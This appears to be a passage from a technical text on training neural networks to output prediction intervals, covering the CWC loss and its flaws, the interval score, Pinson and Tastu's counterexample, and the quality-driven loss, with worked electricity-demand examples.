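An interval of zero width now has a loss of e⁴⁵, so collapse no longer pays. But the jump at the target is still there, and for a width of 0.30 it is larger than before, because the penalty goes from 0 to 1 as soon as coverage falls short. A third form subtracts 1 from the penalty, so that it starts from zero:

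CWC = PINAW + γ(e^(η(1 − α − PICP)) − 1).

The table gives the three losses for a nominal coverage of 90% and η = 50. The normalised width is 0.30 except in the last row.

| Coverage | Original | Additive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Just below 90% | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 89% | 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 88% | 1.12 | 3.02 | 2.02 |
| 80% | 44.8 | 149 | 148 |
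| 0%, with zero width | 0 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Kabir and colleagues justify the continuous form partly because a jump in the loss can produce a very large gradient. This matters little when the network is trained by annealing, which uses no gradients, but removing the jump still helps a random search. If a network misses the target by one outcome in 500, its loss rises by 0.33 under the original form, 1.11 under the additive one and 0.11 under the continuous one. A smaller increase lets the search move back and forth across the target on the way to narrower intervals.

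The loss is continuous as a function of PICP, but PICP itself changes in steps of 1/n, so the continuous form gives gradient descent no more slope to follow than the original.

Adding the penalty to the width has its own drawback, because the forecaster has to make η large enough for coverage to outweigh width. In the original form, the penalty is multiplied by the width, so it doesn't matter whether the width is 0.30 or 0.03, which Pearce and colleagues call an attractive property. With normal errors and a width of 0.30 at 90% coverage, one more percentage point of coverage adds about 0.009 to the normalised width. With η = 50, the continuous penalty for losing that point is 0.65, far more than the width saved, so the target holds. If η were below about 0.9, intervals that missed the target would have the lowest loss.

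Crossed bounds remain a problem under both repairs. Suppose a network covers exactly 90% of the training outcomes and its bounds cross in the other 10% of cases. The penalty does not apply, and the crossed cases have negative widths. If the width is 0.33 in the covered cases and −3 in the rest, the mean width is −0.003, which is lower than any network without crossed bounds can achieve. All three forms therefore need a rule against crossing.

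### Losses that count the size of a miss

A miss of 1 MW and a miss of 100 MW reduce coverage equally. Kabir and colleagues observe that when the loss contains only coverage and width, networks tend to keep their intervals narrow in critical situations, such as sudden rises or falls, and miss by a large amount. Minimising mean width should shift misses towards volatile periods in this way. Kabir and colleagues describe several losses intended to prevent it.

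L. G. Marín's group added to the loss the squared distance between each outcome and the middle of its interval. This pulls the intervals towards the outcomes, including those already covered, so it can move a bound that was in the right place. Their coverage penalty falls gradually from 1 towards zero as coverage rises above the target, rather than switching off at the target, so the loss still rewards some extra coverage.

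G. Zhang's group replaced the exponential with the total distance by which outcomes fall outside their intervals, multiplied by a constant. But this term applies only while coverage is below the 90% target. Once the network reaches the target, the loss is the width alone, so large misses again add nothing to the loss.

Kabir and colleagues proposed

PINAW + ρ × PINAFD + β(1 − α + δ − PICP)².

PINAFD is the average distance of the misses from the nearer bound, divided by the range of the outcomes. The constant ρ, usually 1, weights those distances, and β, which they set to 1,000, weights coverage. The margin δ is α/50, so the coverage target for 90% intervals is 90.2%. They added it because coverage tends to be slightly lower on new data than in training. The last term is 1,000 × 0.022² = 0.48 at 88% coverage and 0.32 at 92%, so it also penalizes excess coverage, which the CWC discourages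 only through its width term.

The distance term applies at every level of coverage, so the loss always penalizes large misses. The paper describes the loss as smooth, but like the continuous CWC it contains a count. The paper reports training with annealing and compares the losses on wind power and electricity demand from the UK grid. In *Neural network-based interval forecasting of construction material prices*, Mir, Kabir and colleagues (2021) applied a loss they call "optimal LUBE" to US asphalt and steel prices and reported more accurate intervals than with three other losses.

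### Applying the method to a series

The LUBE network has no built-in way of handling time, so the forecaster has to turn the series into pairs of inputs and outcomes. To forecast five minutes ahead, Kabir and colleagues used the four latest values and the time of day (the hour plus the minutes divided by 60) as inputs. In *An Interval-Valued Neural Network Approach for Prediction Uncertainty Quantification in Short-term Wind Speed Prediction*, Ak, Zio and Vitelli describe an earlier study of theirs that used the wind speeds in the preceding hours as inputs.

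For a six-hour forecast of the town's demand, one training example might contain the demand at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 and the hour of the forecast, 18, with the demand at 18:00 as the outcome. The next example moves everything forward by an hour. If the time is written as a single number, 23:55 becomes 23.92 and midnight becomes 0, so two neighbouring times look far apart. Forecasters often use the sine and cosine of the time of day instead, because these change smoothly across midnight.

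Some series also vary widely within each time step. Ak and colleagues gave their network a range for each hour's or day's wind speed rather than an average, and treated the outcome as a range too. If the actual range is 4 to 6 metres per second and the prediction interval is 5 to 8, the interval contains half of the actual range, so the outcome counts as half covered. Using ranges gives the network more information about gusts, but the resulting PICP is no longer the share of single observations inside the interval.

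An hourly forecast for the next day needs 24 intervals. A LUBE network outputs only two bounds, so the forecaster has no distribution from which to simulate paths, but can train a separate network for each horizon. If 13% of runs fail and each network is trained once, the chance that at least one of the 24 fails is about 97%. With four random starts for each network, the chance that any horizon has no usable network drops to about 0.7%.

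Alternatively, one network can have 48 outputs, two for each horizon. The loss must measure coverage at each horizon separately. If it pools the horizons, the network can reduce the mean width by covering fewer outcomes at distant horizons, where intervals are wide, and more at near ones. For the town, forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW one hour ahead and 16.7 MW 24 hours ahead. If the loss pools just these two horizons, the narrowest pair of intervals with 90% average coverage covers 93% of outcomes one hour ahead and 87% 24 hours ahead.

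Each network also produces intervals for only one nominal coverage. Kabir and colleagues trained separate networks for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Because the networks are trained independently, an 80% interval can extend beyond the 95% interval for the same hour.

The forecaster must split the data in time order, for example using the first 60% to train, the next 20% to choose between networks and the last 20% to measure coverage. Shuffling the examples could put those from 12:00 and 12:10 in the training data and the one from 12:05 in the test data. The test would then measure how well the network fills gaps in a period it has already seen, rather than how well it forecasts. The input scaling and the range R should also come from the training data alone.

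Choosing a network takes many training runs. Kabir and colleagues tried 5 to 15 hidden units, with four random starts for each size, and kept the network with the lowest loss. That takes 44 runs for one nominal coverage and one horizon, or 1,056 for the 24 horizons in a day of hourly forecasts. For wind power, the best sizes with the original loss were 9 units for 95% intervals, 8 for 90% and 7 for 80%.

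Coverage on the training data is a poor guide to later coverage, because the search narrows the intervals until they only just meet the target. A constant interval is the simplest example. If 100 independent outcomes are sorted by size, an interval from one of them to the one 89 places higher contains exactly 90. The outcomes divide the number line into 101 gaps, and a new outcome is equally likely to land in any of them. The interval includes 89 of these gaps, so its expected coverage is 89/101, or 88.1%. With 1,000 outcomes, the same calculation gives 89.8%, so more data reduces the shortfall. Choosing the narrowest such interval lowers coverage further, and a network with 66 coefficients can fit the training data far more closely than a constant interval can.

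Kabir and colleagues found that some networks had the target coverage on the data used to choose between them but slightly less on the test data. They attributed this to small differences between the two sets. Choosing the network with the lowest loss probably also contributed, since it favours networks that reached the target coverage by luck.

### Swarms, constraints and sets of compromises

Annealing improves one candidate at a time. Many later LUBE researchers used methods that improve a whole population of candidates. In particle swarm optimisation, each "particle" is a complete list of the network's coefficients. For each coefficient, the computer updates a velocity v and then the value x:

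v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v.

Here p is the coefficient's value in the best network this particle has found, and g is its value in the best network any particle has found. The constants ω, c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the previous velocity, p and g each affect the new velocity, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a coefficient is 2 and its velocity is 0.1, with p = 1.5 and g = 1. If ω is 0.7, c₁ and c₂ are both 1.5, and both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is 0.07 − 0.375 − 0.75 = −1.055, and the coefficient moves to 0.945. The particles spread out at first and then gather around the best solutions.

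Pearce and colleagues list several other search methods used with LUBE, including gravitational search and artificial bee colonies. The applications include electricity load, wind speed, gas flow and landslide movement. This variety shows that LUBE became popular, but not that any one search method is best. These methods require only the value of the loss, and its faults affect them all.

For short-term load forecasting, researchers have also dropped the penalty and instead minimised the width subject to PICP being at least 1 − α. A population search can apply this constraint when it compares two candidates. If only one meets the coverage target, the search keeps that one. If both meet it, the search keeps the one with narrower intervals, and if neither does, it keeps the one with higher coverage. The search therefore prefers any network that meets the target to a zero-width network, and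 the forecaster doesn't have to choose η. But it also prefers a network that meets the target with much wider intervals to one that misses it by a single outcome.

Multi-objective methods treat coverage and width as separate aims and return a set of compromises, so they don't need the target fixed in advance. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on one. For example, a network with 90% coverage and a normalised width of 0.30 dominates one with 88% and 0.32. It doesn't dominate a network with 95% and 0.36, or one with 80% and 0.23. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

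Ak and colleagues trained LUBE networks in this way with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. The algorithm creates a population of random networks and calculates the miss rate and normalised width of each. It then sorts them into layers. The first layer contains the networks that no other dominates, the second contains those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. To choose parents, it compares networks in pairs and picks the one in the better layer. If both are in the same layer, it picks the one with fewer close neighbours, which keeps the population spread out. It mixes the parents' coefficients, adds random mutations and pools the offspring with the old population. The best half survives, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of generations. Ak and colleagues kept 50 networks from the final first layer.

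The collapsed network, with zero width and zero coverage, is also on the Pareto front, since no network with positive width dominates it. This is harmless, because a forecaster who wants 90% intervals will ignore it. Choosing the narrowest network that reaches 90% coverage on the training data is a more serious problem, because it again favours networks that reached the target by luck. The forecaster should therefore use later data to choose from the front.

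In their earlier wind-speed study, Ak and colleagues compared NSGA-II with a single-objective genetic algorithm and with annealing, and they say that its intervals "compare well" with those from LUBE. This modest claim suggests that the main gain is a choice of compromises between coverage and width, rather than narrower intervals at a given coverage. That choice helps a grid operator who is still deciding how much reserve to buy, because the front shows how much the intervals widen for each extra point of coverage.

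Other researchers have combined a multi-objective search with changes to the network or to the search itself. In *ANN-based interval forecasting of streamflow discharges using the LUBE method and MOFIPS*, Taormina and Chau applied a multi-objective particle swarm to river flow. *A Novel Neural Network-based Multi-objective Evolution Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method* criticizes earlier work on LUBE for its networks as well as its single objective. It argues that ordinary feedforward networks can't represent how a series changes over time, while recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, take too much computing. The first objection is too strong if the inputs include past values, as they did for Kabir and colleagues, but a network with four lagged inputs can't respond to anything older.

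Pearce and colleagues also object that a single LUBE network allows for data noise but not for model uncertainty, a problem that changing the search method does not solve. Where there are few training examples, such as in extreme heat, the loss has little influence on the bounds, so they may be narrow or wide by accident. Training several networks can reveal this, as in the bootstrap method. Kavousi-Fard, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2016), in *A new fuzzy-based combined prediction interval for wind power forecasting*, had already combined the intervals of several LUBE networks, though they did so to overcome the unstable performance of single ones.

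## Scoring coverage and width in one number

Khosravi and co-workers used the CWC both to train networks and to rank forecasts from different methods. A formula used for ranking should give the best forecast the best score. Pinson and Tastu (2014) showed in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* that the CWC can give a better score to a forecaster who deliberately issues useless intervals than to one who knows the true distribution. The interval score, an older formula, also combines coverage and width in one number but does not have this fault.

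### Consistent scoring functions

Suppose an employer pays a forecaster more when the average penalty on the forecasts is lower. If the employer asks for one quantity but reporting a different one gives a lower average penalty, the forecaster earns more by reporting the different one. The power cuts in the earlier example have a mean length of one hour and a median of 0.69 hours. If the employer asks for the mean but bases pay on absolute error, the forecaster does best to report 0.69 hours, because the median minimises the average absolute error. If pay depended on squared error, the best report would be the mean, one hour.

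Brehmer and Gneiting call a scoring function S consistent for a quantity if

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every distribution in a given class, where Y is the outcome, t is the correct value of the quantity and x is any other report. The function is strictly consistent if only correct values reach the minimum. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. The definition refers to a particular quantity, so a score for intervals can be consistent for the equal-tailed interval and not for the shortest one.

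The same reasoning applies to training, because the search keeps whatever outputs give the lowest loss. If the loss is lowest for an interval the designer doesn't want, more data and a better search only bring the network closer to that interval.

### The interval score

Winkler proposed the interval score in 1972. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, it is

- U − L if y falls inside the interval
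- (U − L) + (2/α)(L − y) if y is below L
- (U − L) + (2/α)(y − U) if y is above U

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20. If the interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 65, the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. If the outcome were 55, the score would be 20. An interval from 40 to 66 would score 26 with either outcome.

Each unit by which an outcome misses a 90% interval therefore counts as much as 20 units of width. The weight is 10 for an 80% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. Kabir and colleagues describe this as giving the distance of a miss much higher priority than width. But the weight isn't arbitrary, because it determines which interval scores best.

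The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for each bound, so fitting a pair of bounds to it is the same as fitting the two quantiles by quantile regression. The equal-tailed interval therefore has the lowest expected score. For a 90% interval, raising the upper bound by one megawatt adds 1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 20 when the outcome is at least a megawatt above the original bound, so it lowers the expected score only if that happens more than one time in 20. If the penalty were 10 per megawatt instead of 20, the best interval would leave 10% of outcomes on each side and cover only 80%.

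For a grid operator, the interval score can represent a cost in dollars. Suppose reserves cost $50 per megawatt in either direction, and each megawatt of shortfall costs $1,000. The operator's bill is then $50 times the 90% interval score. If reserves cost $25 per megawatt, a megawatt of shortfall would cost 40 times as much as a megawatt of reserves, and the 95% interval would be the cheapest.

Other scoring functions are also consistent for the equal-tailed interval. For example, a forecaster could take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring, so that an outcome of 20 above an upper bound of 10 adds the same penalty as an outcome of 200 above an upper bound of 100. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that, among the consistent scores, only the interval score also treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the bounds and the outcome all increase by the same amount.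 The only exceptions are rescaled versions of it and versions that add a term unaffected by the forecast. The M4 and M5 competitions, the Global Energy Forecasting Competition and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub have all used some version of the interval score, explicitly or implicitly.

The table shows the expected score for the town's one-hour forecasts, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Every interval is scored as a 90% interval.

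| Width (MW) | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (half the correct width) | 59% | 62.7 |
| 29.6 (10% too narrow) | 86% | 41.9 |
| 32.9 (correct) | 90% | 41.3 |
| 65.8 (twice the correct width) | 99.9% | 65.8 |

Halving the width worsens the score about as much as doubling it. Near the correct width, however, the score hardly changes. Intervals that miss 14% of outcomes instead of 10% score only 1.5% worse, so a forecaster with better inputs but poorly calibrated intervals could easily outscore one whose intervals are perfectly calibrated. Calibration can't be judged from the score alone, so a user who needs 90% coverage should check coverage separately.

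The average score also depends on the units and the size of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the hours and 3 in the other half, the volatile hours contribute three quarters of the total. That weighting is reasonable when the score represents one operator's costs. But in a comparison across many series, the series with the largest scores dominate the average unless the researcher rescales the scores.

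### Pinson and Tastu's counterexample

Pinson and Tastu consider a series of independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with density

g(x) = 12(x − ½)².

The density is U-shaped. It is 3 at each end and falls to zero in the middle, so most outcomes are close to 0 or 1. Their argument has four premises:

1. A score for ranking forecasts must give its best value to perfect forecasts. Otherwise a forecaster can improve the score without trying to improve the forecasts.
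2. The perfect 90% interval for this series runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, or from 0.017 to 0.983.
3. This interval covers 90% of outcomes, so the CWC adds no penalty and equals the width, 0.966.
4. Another forecaster issues the full range from 0 to 1 at random 90% of the time, and the single point 0.5 the rest of the time. The full range always covers the outcome and the point never does, so coverage is again 90%. The CWC equals the mean width, 0.9.

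The second forecaster gets the better score with intervals that contain no information. Pinson and Tastu conclude that the CWC is not proper, meaning it fails the first premise, and that comparisons based on it can't establish which method is better. They criticize, among others, two papers in which Khosravi and co-workers used the CWC to compare methods of forecasting wind power.

The interval score reverses the ranking. Outcomes fall outside the perfect interval by an average of 0.00087, counting covered outcomes as zero, so its expected score is 0.966 + 20 × 0.00087, or about 0.98. The other forecaster scores 1 when the interval is the full range. When it is the single point, the outcome is 0.375 away on average, so the average score is 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. The forecaster's expected score is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65.

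The argument changes little if its second premise uses the shortest interval instead of the equal-tailed one, since LUBE looks for narrow intervals. The shortest 90% interval for the U-shaped density starts at one end of the range, for example from 0 to 0.964, and is still wider than 0.9.

The premises also include coverage of exactly 90%, which holds only in the long run. In a record of 1,000 cases, the random forecaster can guarantee 90% coverage by giving the full range for exactly 900 of them. This is a further advantage, because the perfect forecaster's coverage varies by chance and falls below 90% in nearly half of such records. In the original CWC with η = 50, one miss more than the allowed 100 raises the perfect forecaster's value from 0.97 to 1.98.

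### How far the counterexample reaches

The trick works because width grows more slowly as coverage rises. For the U-shaped density, a central interval that covers a share p of outcomes has width p^(1/3). Covering 50% of outcomes takes a width of 0.79, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.03. A forecaster can therefore give a tenth of the cases intervals of zero width and widen the rest only slightly to cover all their outcomes.

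With a single-peaked distribution, each extra point of coverage requires more width than the last, so the trick increases the mean width. Suppose the town's forecaster issues a single point in 5% of hours. The intervals in the other hours then need 94.7% coverage to keep the average at 90%, which makes them 38.8 MW wide. The mean width is 36.8 MW, compared with 32.9 MW for ordinary 90% intervals, which correctly receive the better CWC.

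The U shape is an extreme case, but distributions with two peaks do occur, as when a wind farm is usually either idle or at full output. A network can use any input unrelated to the outcome in place of a coin toss. During training, it may learn to collapse the intervals for some values of that input if doing so lowers the loss.

A more common problem can arise whenever the size of the noise varies over time. In the earlier two-regime example, each regime has a single-peaked distribution, but moving misses from calm to volatile periods still reduces the mean width. The CWC ranks the resulting intervals first because average coverage stays at 90%, even though their interval score is about 4% worse.

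| Forecast | Mean width, which determines the CWC | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped density, perfect interval | 0.966 | 0.98 |
| U-shaped density, full range or single point | 0.900 | 1.65 |
| Two regimes, 90% coverage in each | 6.58 | 8.25 |
| Two regimes, 96% when calm and 84% when volatile | 6.27 | 8.58 |

The interval score doesn't reward this shift, because its condition for the best upper bound, P(y > U) = α/2, applies separately in every set of circumstances. Extra coverage in calm hours therefore can't make up for a shortfall in volatile ones, as it can under the CWC. Electricity demand, wind power and prices all have noise that changes over time, so for most users this is a more important objection to the CWC than the U-shaped density.

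### The replies and the later use of the CWC

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) raised similar concerns in a one-page comment, *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to both comments in the same journal with *Closure to the Discussion*. The reply analyses how the CWC affected the quality of the intervals in the two criticised papers and discusses other ways to construct and evaluate intervals.

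A revised, additive form of the CWC followed in 2015. Shi, Liang and Dinavahi (2017), in *Direct Interval Forecast of Uncertain Wind Power Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit it to Shrivastava, Khosravi and Panigrahi and say that it overcomes the "multiplication drawback" of the original. It does stop networks from improving their score by shrinking every interval to zero width. But once coverage reaches the target, the original, additive and continuous forms all equal the normalised width, so the random forecaster still gets the better (lower) score, 0.9 against 0.966.

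Shi and colleagues added another term for training, the average of (U − y)² + (L − y)², to use the observed values and get more symmetric intervals. For an interval with midpoint m and width w, this sum equals 2(m − y)² + w²/2, so the term rewards an accurate midpoint but also adds a second penalty on width. In the counterexample, both forecasters' intervals have the same midpoint, and the random forecaster still scores better, by about 0.08. When the noise varies, the squared width penalizes wide intervals even more, which strengthens the incentive to move misses to volatile periods.

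Other researchers objected that the original penalty was too severe. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives an example of two sets of intervals with similar coverage, one much narrower than the other. The narrower set has a CWC of 1.212 and the wider one 0.300, presumably because the narrower set falls just short of the target coverage. The paper proposes a new version of the CWC to solve this problem.

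The criterion remains in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary measure for comparing methods, with η still set to 50. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* describes the interval score as closer to what a good interval should achieve, and modifies it to favour wider intervals over larger misses when coverage is well below the target.

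A paper that uses the CWC as its only combined score is still informative if it also reports coverage and mean width. If two methods have the same coverage and one produces intervals that are 30% narrower, shifting misses between regimes is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since it reduced mean width by only 5% in the two-regime example. A difference of a few per cent is not enough to show that one method forecasts better.

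### Why the shortest interval has no score

The interval score solves the problem for users who want equal-tailed intervals, but it penalises forecasters who report the shortest interval instead. For the power cuts, the 90% equal-tailed interval, from 0.05 to 3.00 hours, has an expected score of 3.97. The shortest interval, from 0 to 2.30 hours, has a worse expected score of 4.30, because its misses are all above the upper bound and larger on average. LUBE aims for narrow intervals, but Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, for broad classes of distributions, no score is consistent for the shortest interval.

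Their simplest example, which comes from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, uses two distributions made of flat pieces. At 90% nominal coverage they are:

- Distribution A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest interval is 0 to 1.
- Distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest interval is 0 to 2.

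Now suppose the outcome comes from B with probability λ and from A otherwise. If λ is above zero, even one in a million, some of the probability lies between 1 and 2, so the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 90%. The shortest interval that reaches 90% is then 0 to 2, which doubles the correct width.

No average penalty can reproduce this jump. Let D(λ) be the expected score of the interval from 0 to 1, minus that of the interval from 0 to 2. Expected scores under a mixture are weighted averages, so

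D(λ) = (1 − λ)D(0) + λD(1),

which is a straight line. A strictly consistent score needs D(0) to be negative, because 0 to 1 is correct under A, and D(λ) to be positive for every λ above zero. If D(0) were −1 and D(1) were 1, D(0.01) would be −0.98, and the score would still prefer the wrong interval. A straight line can't be negative at zero and positive immediately afterwards, whatever the scoring function.

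Brehmer and Gneiting extended the result beyond flat pieces to classes containing distributions with gaps on either side of the shortest interval, and the shifted, stretched and mixed versions of those distributions. For counts, the result holds even for a class of single-peaked distributions, if the class is broad enough. Fissler and colleagues showed that allowing infinite penalties does not help for classes that include all distributions with bounded densities.

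Both proofs for continuous outcomes rely on gaps where the density is zero. In the example, the upper bound jumps because A has no probability between 1 and 2. If A had a little probability there, the bound would move gradually as λ increased, and the argument would fail. Brehmer and Gneiting therefore leave open whether a score exists for classes of distributions whose density is positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. Fissler and colleagues leave a closely related case open but conjecture that no such score exists. Many models of real series use distributions with positive density everywhere, and the proofs don't cover them.

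Scoring is easier in two cases. If every distribution under consideration is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one, so the interval score works for both. Modal intervals, which have a fixed width, have a consistent score that gives one point for each outcome inside the interval. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that this is essentially the only consistent score for modal intervals. If every forecaster must issue intervals 30 MW wide, for example, an operator can rank the forecasters by PICP.

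### Losses computed over a whole sample

These results concern scores that penalize each forecast separately and average the penalties. The CWC instead combines the coverage and mean width of the whole sample in a nonlinear formula. The proof that no score exists for the shortest interval therefore does not rule out finding it with a loss like the CWC.

Such a loss can find the shortest 90% interval in a simple case. If the power cuts are independent and their distribution never changes, a forecaster can take a long record and choose the narrowest constant interval that covers 90% of it. With enough data, the result will be close to the true shortest interval, 0 to 2.30 hours. This works because the loss is calculated from the coverage of the whole sample, whereas a score for a single forecast is calculated from only one outcome.

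When the distribution changes with circumstances, however, minimizing the same loss no longer means finding the shortest 90% interval in each set of circumstances. In the two-regime example, the shifted intervals have a lower loss. Any formula that uses only average coverage and mean width, and rewards narrower intervals at the same coverage, has this problem.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by calculating coverage separately for calm and volatile periods and requiring 90% in each. Minimizing the loss then gives intervals closer to the shortest ones with 90% coverage in each regime. But the requirement applies only to the groups the forecaster has chosen.

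Whole-sample losses also create a problem in evaluation because the value of one forecast depends on the others. Suppose an evaluator judges a year of daily 90% intervals by the CWC. By December 21, the forecaster has covered 329 of 355 outcomes. Even if all ten remaining intervals miss, coverage for the year will be 329/365, or 90.1%. The forecaster can therefore lower the CWC by issuing single points for the rest of the year, even though users may still need a range for those days. Under the interval score, each miss would add its own penalty.

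### Training on the interval score

Since the interval score is consistent for the equal-tailed interval, it can replace the CWC as a training loss. The network still outputs both bounds directly, but it is now trained to leave 5% of outcomes beyond each bound of a 90% interval, in all circumstances. The designer can no longer narrow the interval by moving probability from one tail to the other.

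Wan, Xu, Pinson and colleagues (2014) used the interval score as part of such a loss in *Optimal Prediction Intervals of Wind Power Generation*. They objected to the CWC as a measure of overall quality, and to LUBE's conventional networks because they need a lot of computation and tend to overfit.

Their network is an extreme learning machine, which has a single hidden layer with random, fixed coefficients, so only the output weights need training. Since the outputs are weighted sums of fixed hidden values, ordinary squared-error training takes one matrix calculation instead of many small steps.

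The correct bounds aren't in the data, so Wan and colleagues started with artificial ones, made by raising and lowering each observed value. Fitting these targets gave a first set of output weights. They then placed a swarm of candidate solutions around those weights and used particle swarm optimisation to minimise

|PICP − (1 − α)| + normalised interval score,

summed over all the nominal levels. A single search produced 90%, 95% and 99% intervals together, with constraints to keep the levels compatible, which separately trained LUBE networks lack.

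This loss adds the coverage error to the interval score. Wan and colleagues included it because the score doesn't show how much of the penalty comes from poor coverage and how much from width, and they wanted coverage to take priority. For the town's intervals, if the normalised score is 0.3, making them 10% too narrow raises the score by less than 0.005, while the coverage error adds 0.039 to the loss.

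Adding the coverage error doesn't change the optimal intervals when data are plentiful and the network can represent the true quantiles, because the equal-tailed intervals minimise both terms. If the network is too limited to represent those quantiles, the terms can conflict, and the search may produce worse bounds in some circumstances to bring average coverage closer to the target. Like the CWC, the combined loss includes a count of covered observations, so the method needs a swarm search.

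Wan and colleagues tested the method on hourly output from two Australian wind farms, Challicum Hills in Victoria and Starfish Hill in South Australia. They forecast one hour ahead using only past output. They tested on data from March to August 2010 for Challicum Hills and January to May 2010 for Starfish Hill, and trained on earlier data. The 90% intervals covered 90.80% of outcomes at Challicum Hills and 90.91% at Starfish Hill. If the test records were complete and misses were independent, the margins of error would be about 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, so both results are consistent with average coverage of 90%.

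The method's coverage was within one percentage point of the target at all three nominal levels and at both farms. It also had better interval scores than all five alternatives: the historical distribution of output, a constant normal distribution, persistence, exponential smoothing and quantile regression. Persistence and exponential smoothing, which both assumed normal errors, had particularly poor coverage at the higher levels.

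Quantile regression was the strongest competitor, with coverage almost as good as the new method's. It already minimises the interval score, written as two pinball losses, so the new objective probably explains little of the remaining difference. Wan and colleagues credit the network's greater flexibility. Their test supports training a flexible network on a loss built around the interval score, but they did not train the same network on the CWC, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the network.

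## Training the bounds by gradient descent

A random search can train a network with a few dozen weights, but modern networks have thousands or millions, and developers train them by gradient descent. Pearce and colleagues adapted LUBE to gradient descent by replacing the CWC with the quality-driven (QD) loss. They derived its coverage penalty from a statistical model of the number of covered outcomes, then smoothed that number so the loss has a usable gradient.

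### Deriving the penalty

Suppose each interval covers its outcome with probability 1 − α and the misses are independent. The number of covered outcomes, c, among n cases then follows a binomial distribution. When n is more than about 50, this distribution is close to a normal one with mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). The negative logarithm of its density, apart from a constant, is

(c − n(1 − α))² / (2nα(1 − α)) = n(1 − α − PICP)² / (2α(1 − α)).

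Pearce and colleagues apply this penalty only when coverage is below the target. They multiply it by a constant λ, which absorbs the 2, and add a measure of width:

QD = captured width + λ × n/(α(1 − α)) × max(0, 1 − α − PICP)².

The standard error of PICP is √(α(1 − α)/n), so the penalty is λ times the square of the shortfall measured in standard errors. For 95% intervals and 100 cases, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and a one-point shortfall adds 0.21λ to the loss. With 500 cases it adds 1.05λ, because the same shortfall is stronger evidence that the intervals are too narrow, whereas the CWC's penalty depends only on the size of the shortfall.

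Gradient descent usually calculates the loss on a small random batch of training examples at each step. Pearce and colleagues accept that misses may not be independent for points close together, but believe independence holds well enough within a random batch. It holds less well for consecutive points in a time series. If neighbouring misses have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, 100 consecutive hours contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the penalty is three times too large. Drawing the 100 hours at random from a year puts them about 88 hours apart on average, which removes most of the dependence within a batch. Random sampling doesn't add information to the record, though, so a network can reach 95% coverage over a quiet year and fall well short in the next.

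Small batches also raise the coverage at which the average loss is lowest. If the intervals cover exactly 95% of the training outcomes, 38% of batches of 100 fall below the target by chance and incur a penalty, which batches above the target do not offset. Pearce and colleagues mostly used λ = 15 and batches of 100. With those settings, and normal noise whose standard deviation is 0.3 times that of the outcomes, the average loss is lowest at about 98% coverage, compared with about 97% when λ = 1. This effect of λ probably explains why they found it convenient for adjusting coverage. The coverage above 95% also offsets some of the coverage lost to overfitting.

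### Captured width

The QD loss averages only the widths of intervals that contain their outcomes. Pearce and colleagues chose this "captured" width so that narrowing an interval that misses its outcome does not reduce the loss.

Using captured width removes the advantage of Pinson and Tastu's trick of randomly issuing either the full range from 0 to 1 or a single point. The single points never cover an outcome, so only the full-range intervals count and the captured width is 1, compared with 0.966 for the perfect forecaster. Shrinking every interval to zero width isn't rewarded either, because the loss adds the coverage penalty to the width instead of multiplying them. With 100 cases and a 95% target, the penalty for zero coverage is 1,900λ.

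However, captured width increases the reward for moving misses to volatile periods. In the two-regime example, this shift reduces the mean width by 5%, but it reduces the captured width by 7%, from 6.58 to 6.12, because more of the wide intervals miss and drop out of the average. The penalty depends only on the total number of misses, so it does not prevent the shift.

### Smoothing the count

The QD penalty still depends on a count of the outcomes inside the interval, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide gradient descent. In the ten-point example of Pearce and colleagues, the outcomes run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, the target is 80% coverage, and the lower bound stays at 0.15. The best upper bound is 0.9, but without smoothing, every step lowers the upper bound and training never converges.

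Pearce and colleagues replaced the indicator of whether an interval covers its outcome with

σ(s(y − L)) × σ(s(U − y)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The product is close to 1 well inside the interval, close to 0 well outside it, and about a half at a bound. The softening factor s sets how sharply it changes. With s = 160 and λ = 15, the upper bound in the ten-point example settles at about 0.925.

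They used s = 160 for all their benchmark datasets, after scaling the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1. For the town, whose demand has a standard deviation of 16.7 MW, the sigmoid then rises from 1% to 99% within half a megawatt on either side of a bound. With 95% one-hour intervals, a batch of 100 contains about one outcome on average that close to either bound, and a third of batches contain none, so the slope of the penalty is very noisy. If the starting intervals are far from all the outcomes, the smoothed count is also almost flat, and training may never correct them.

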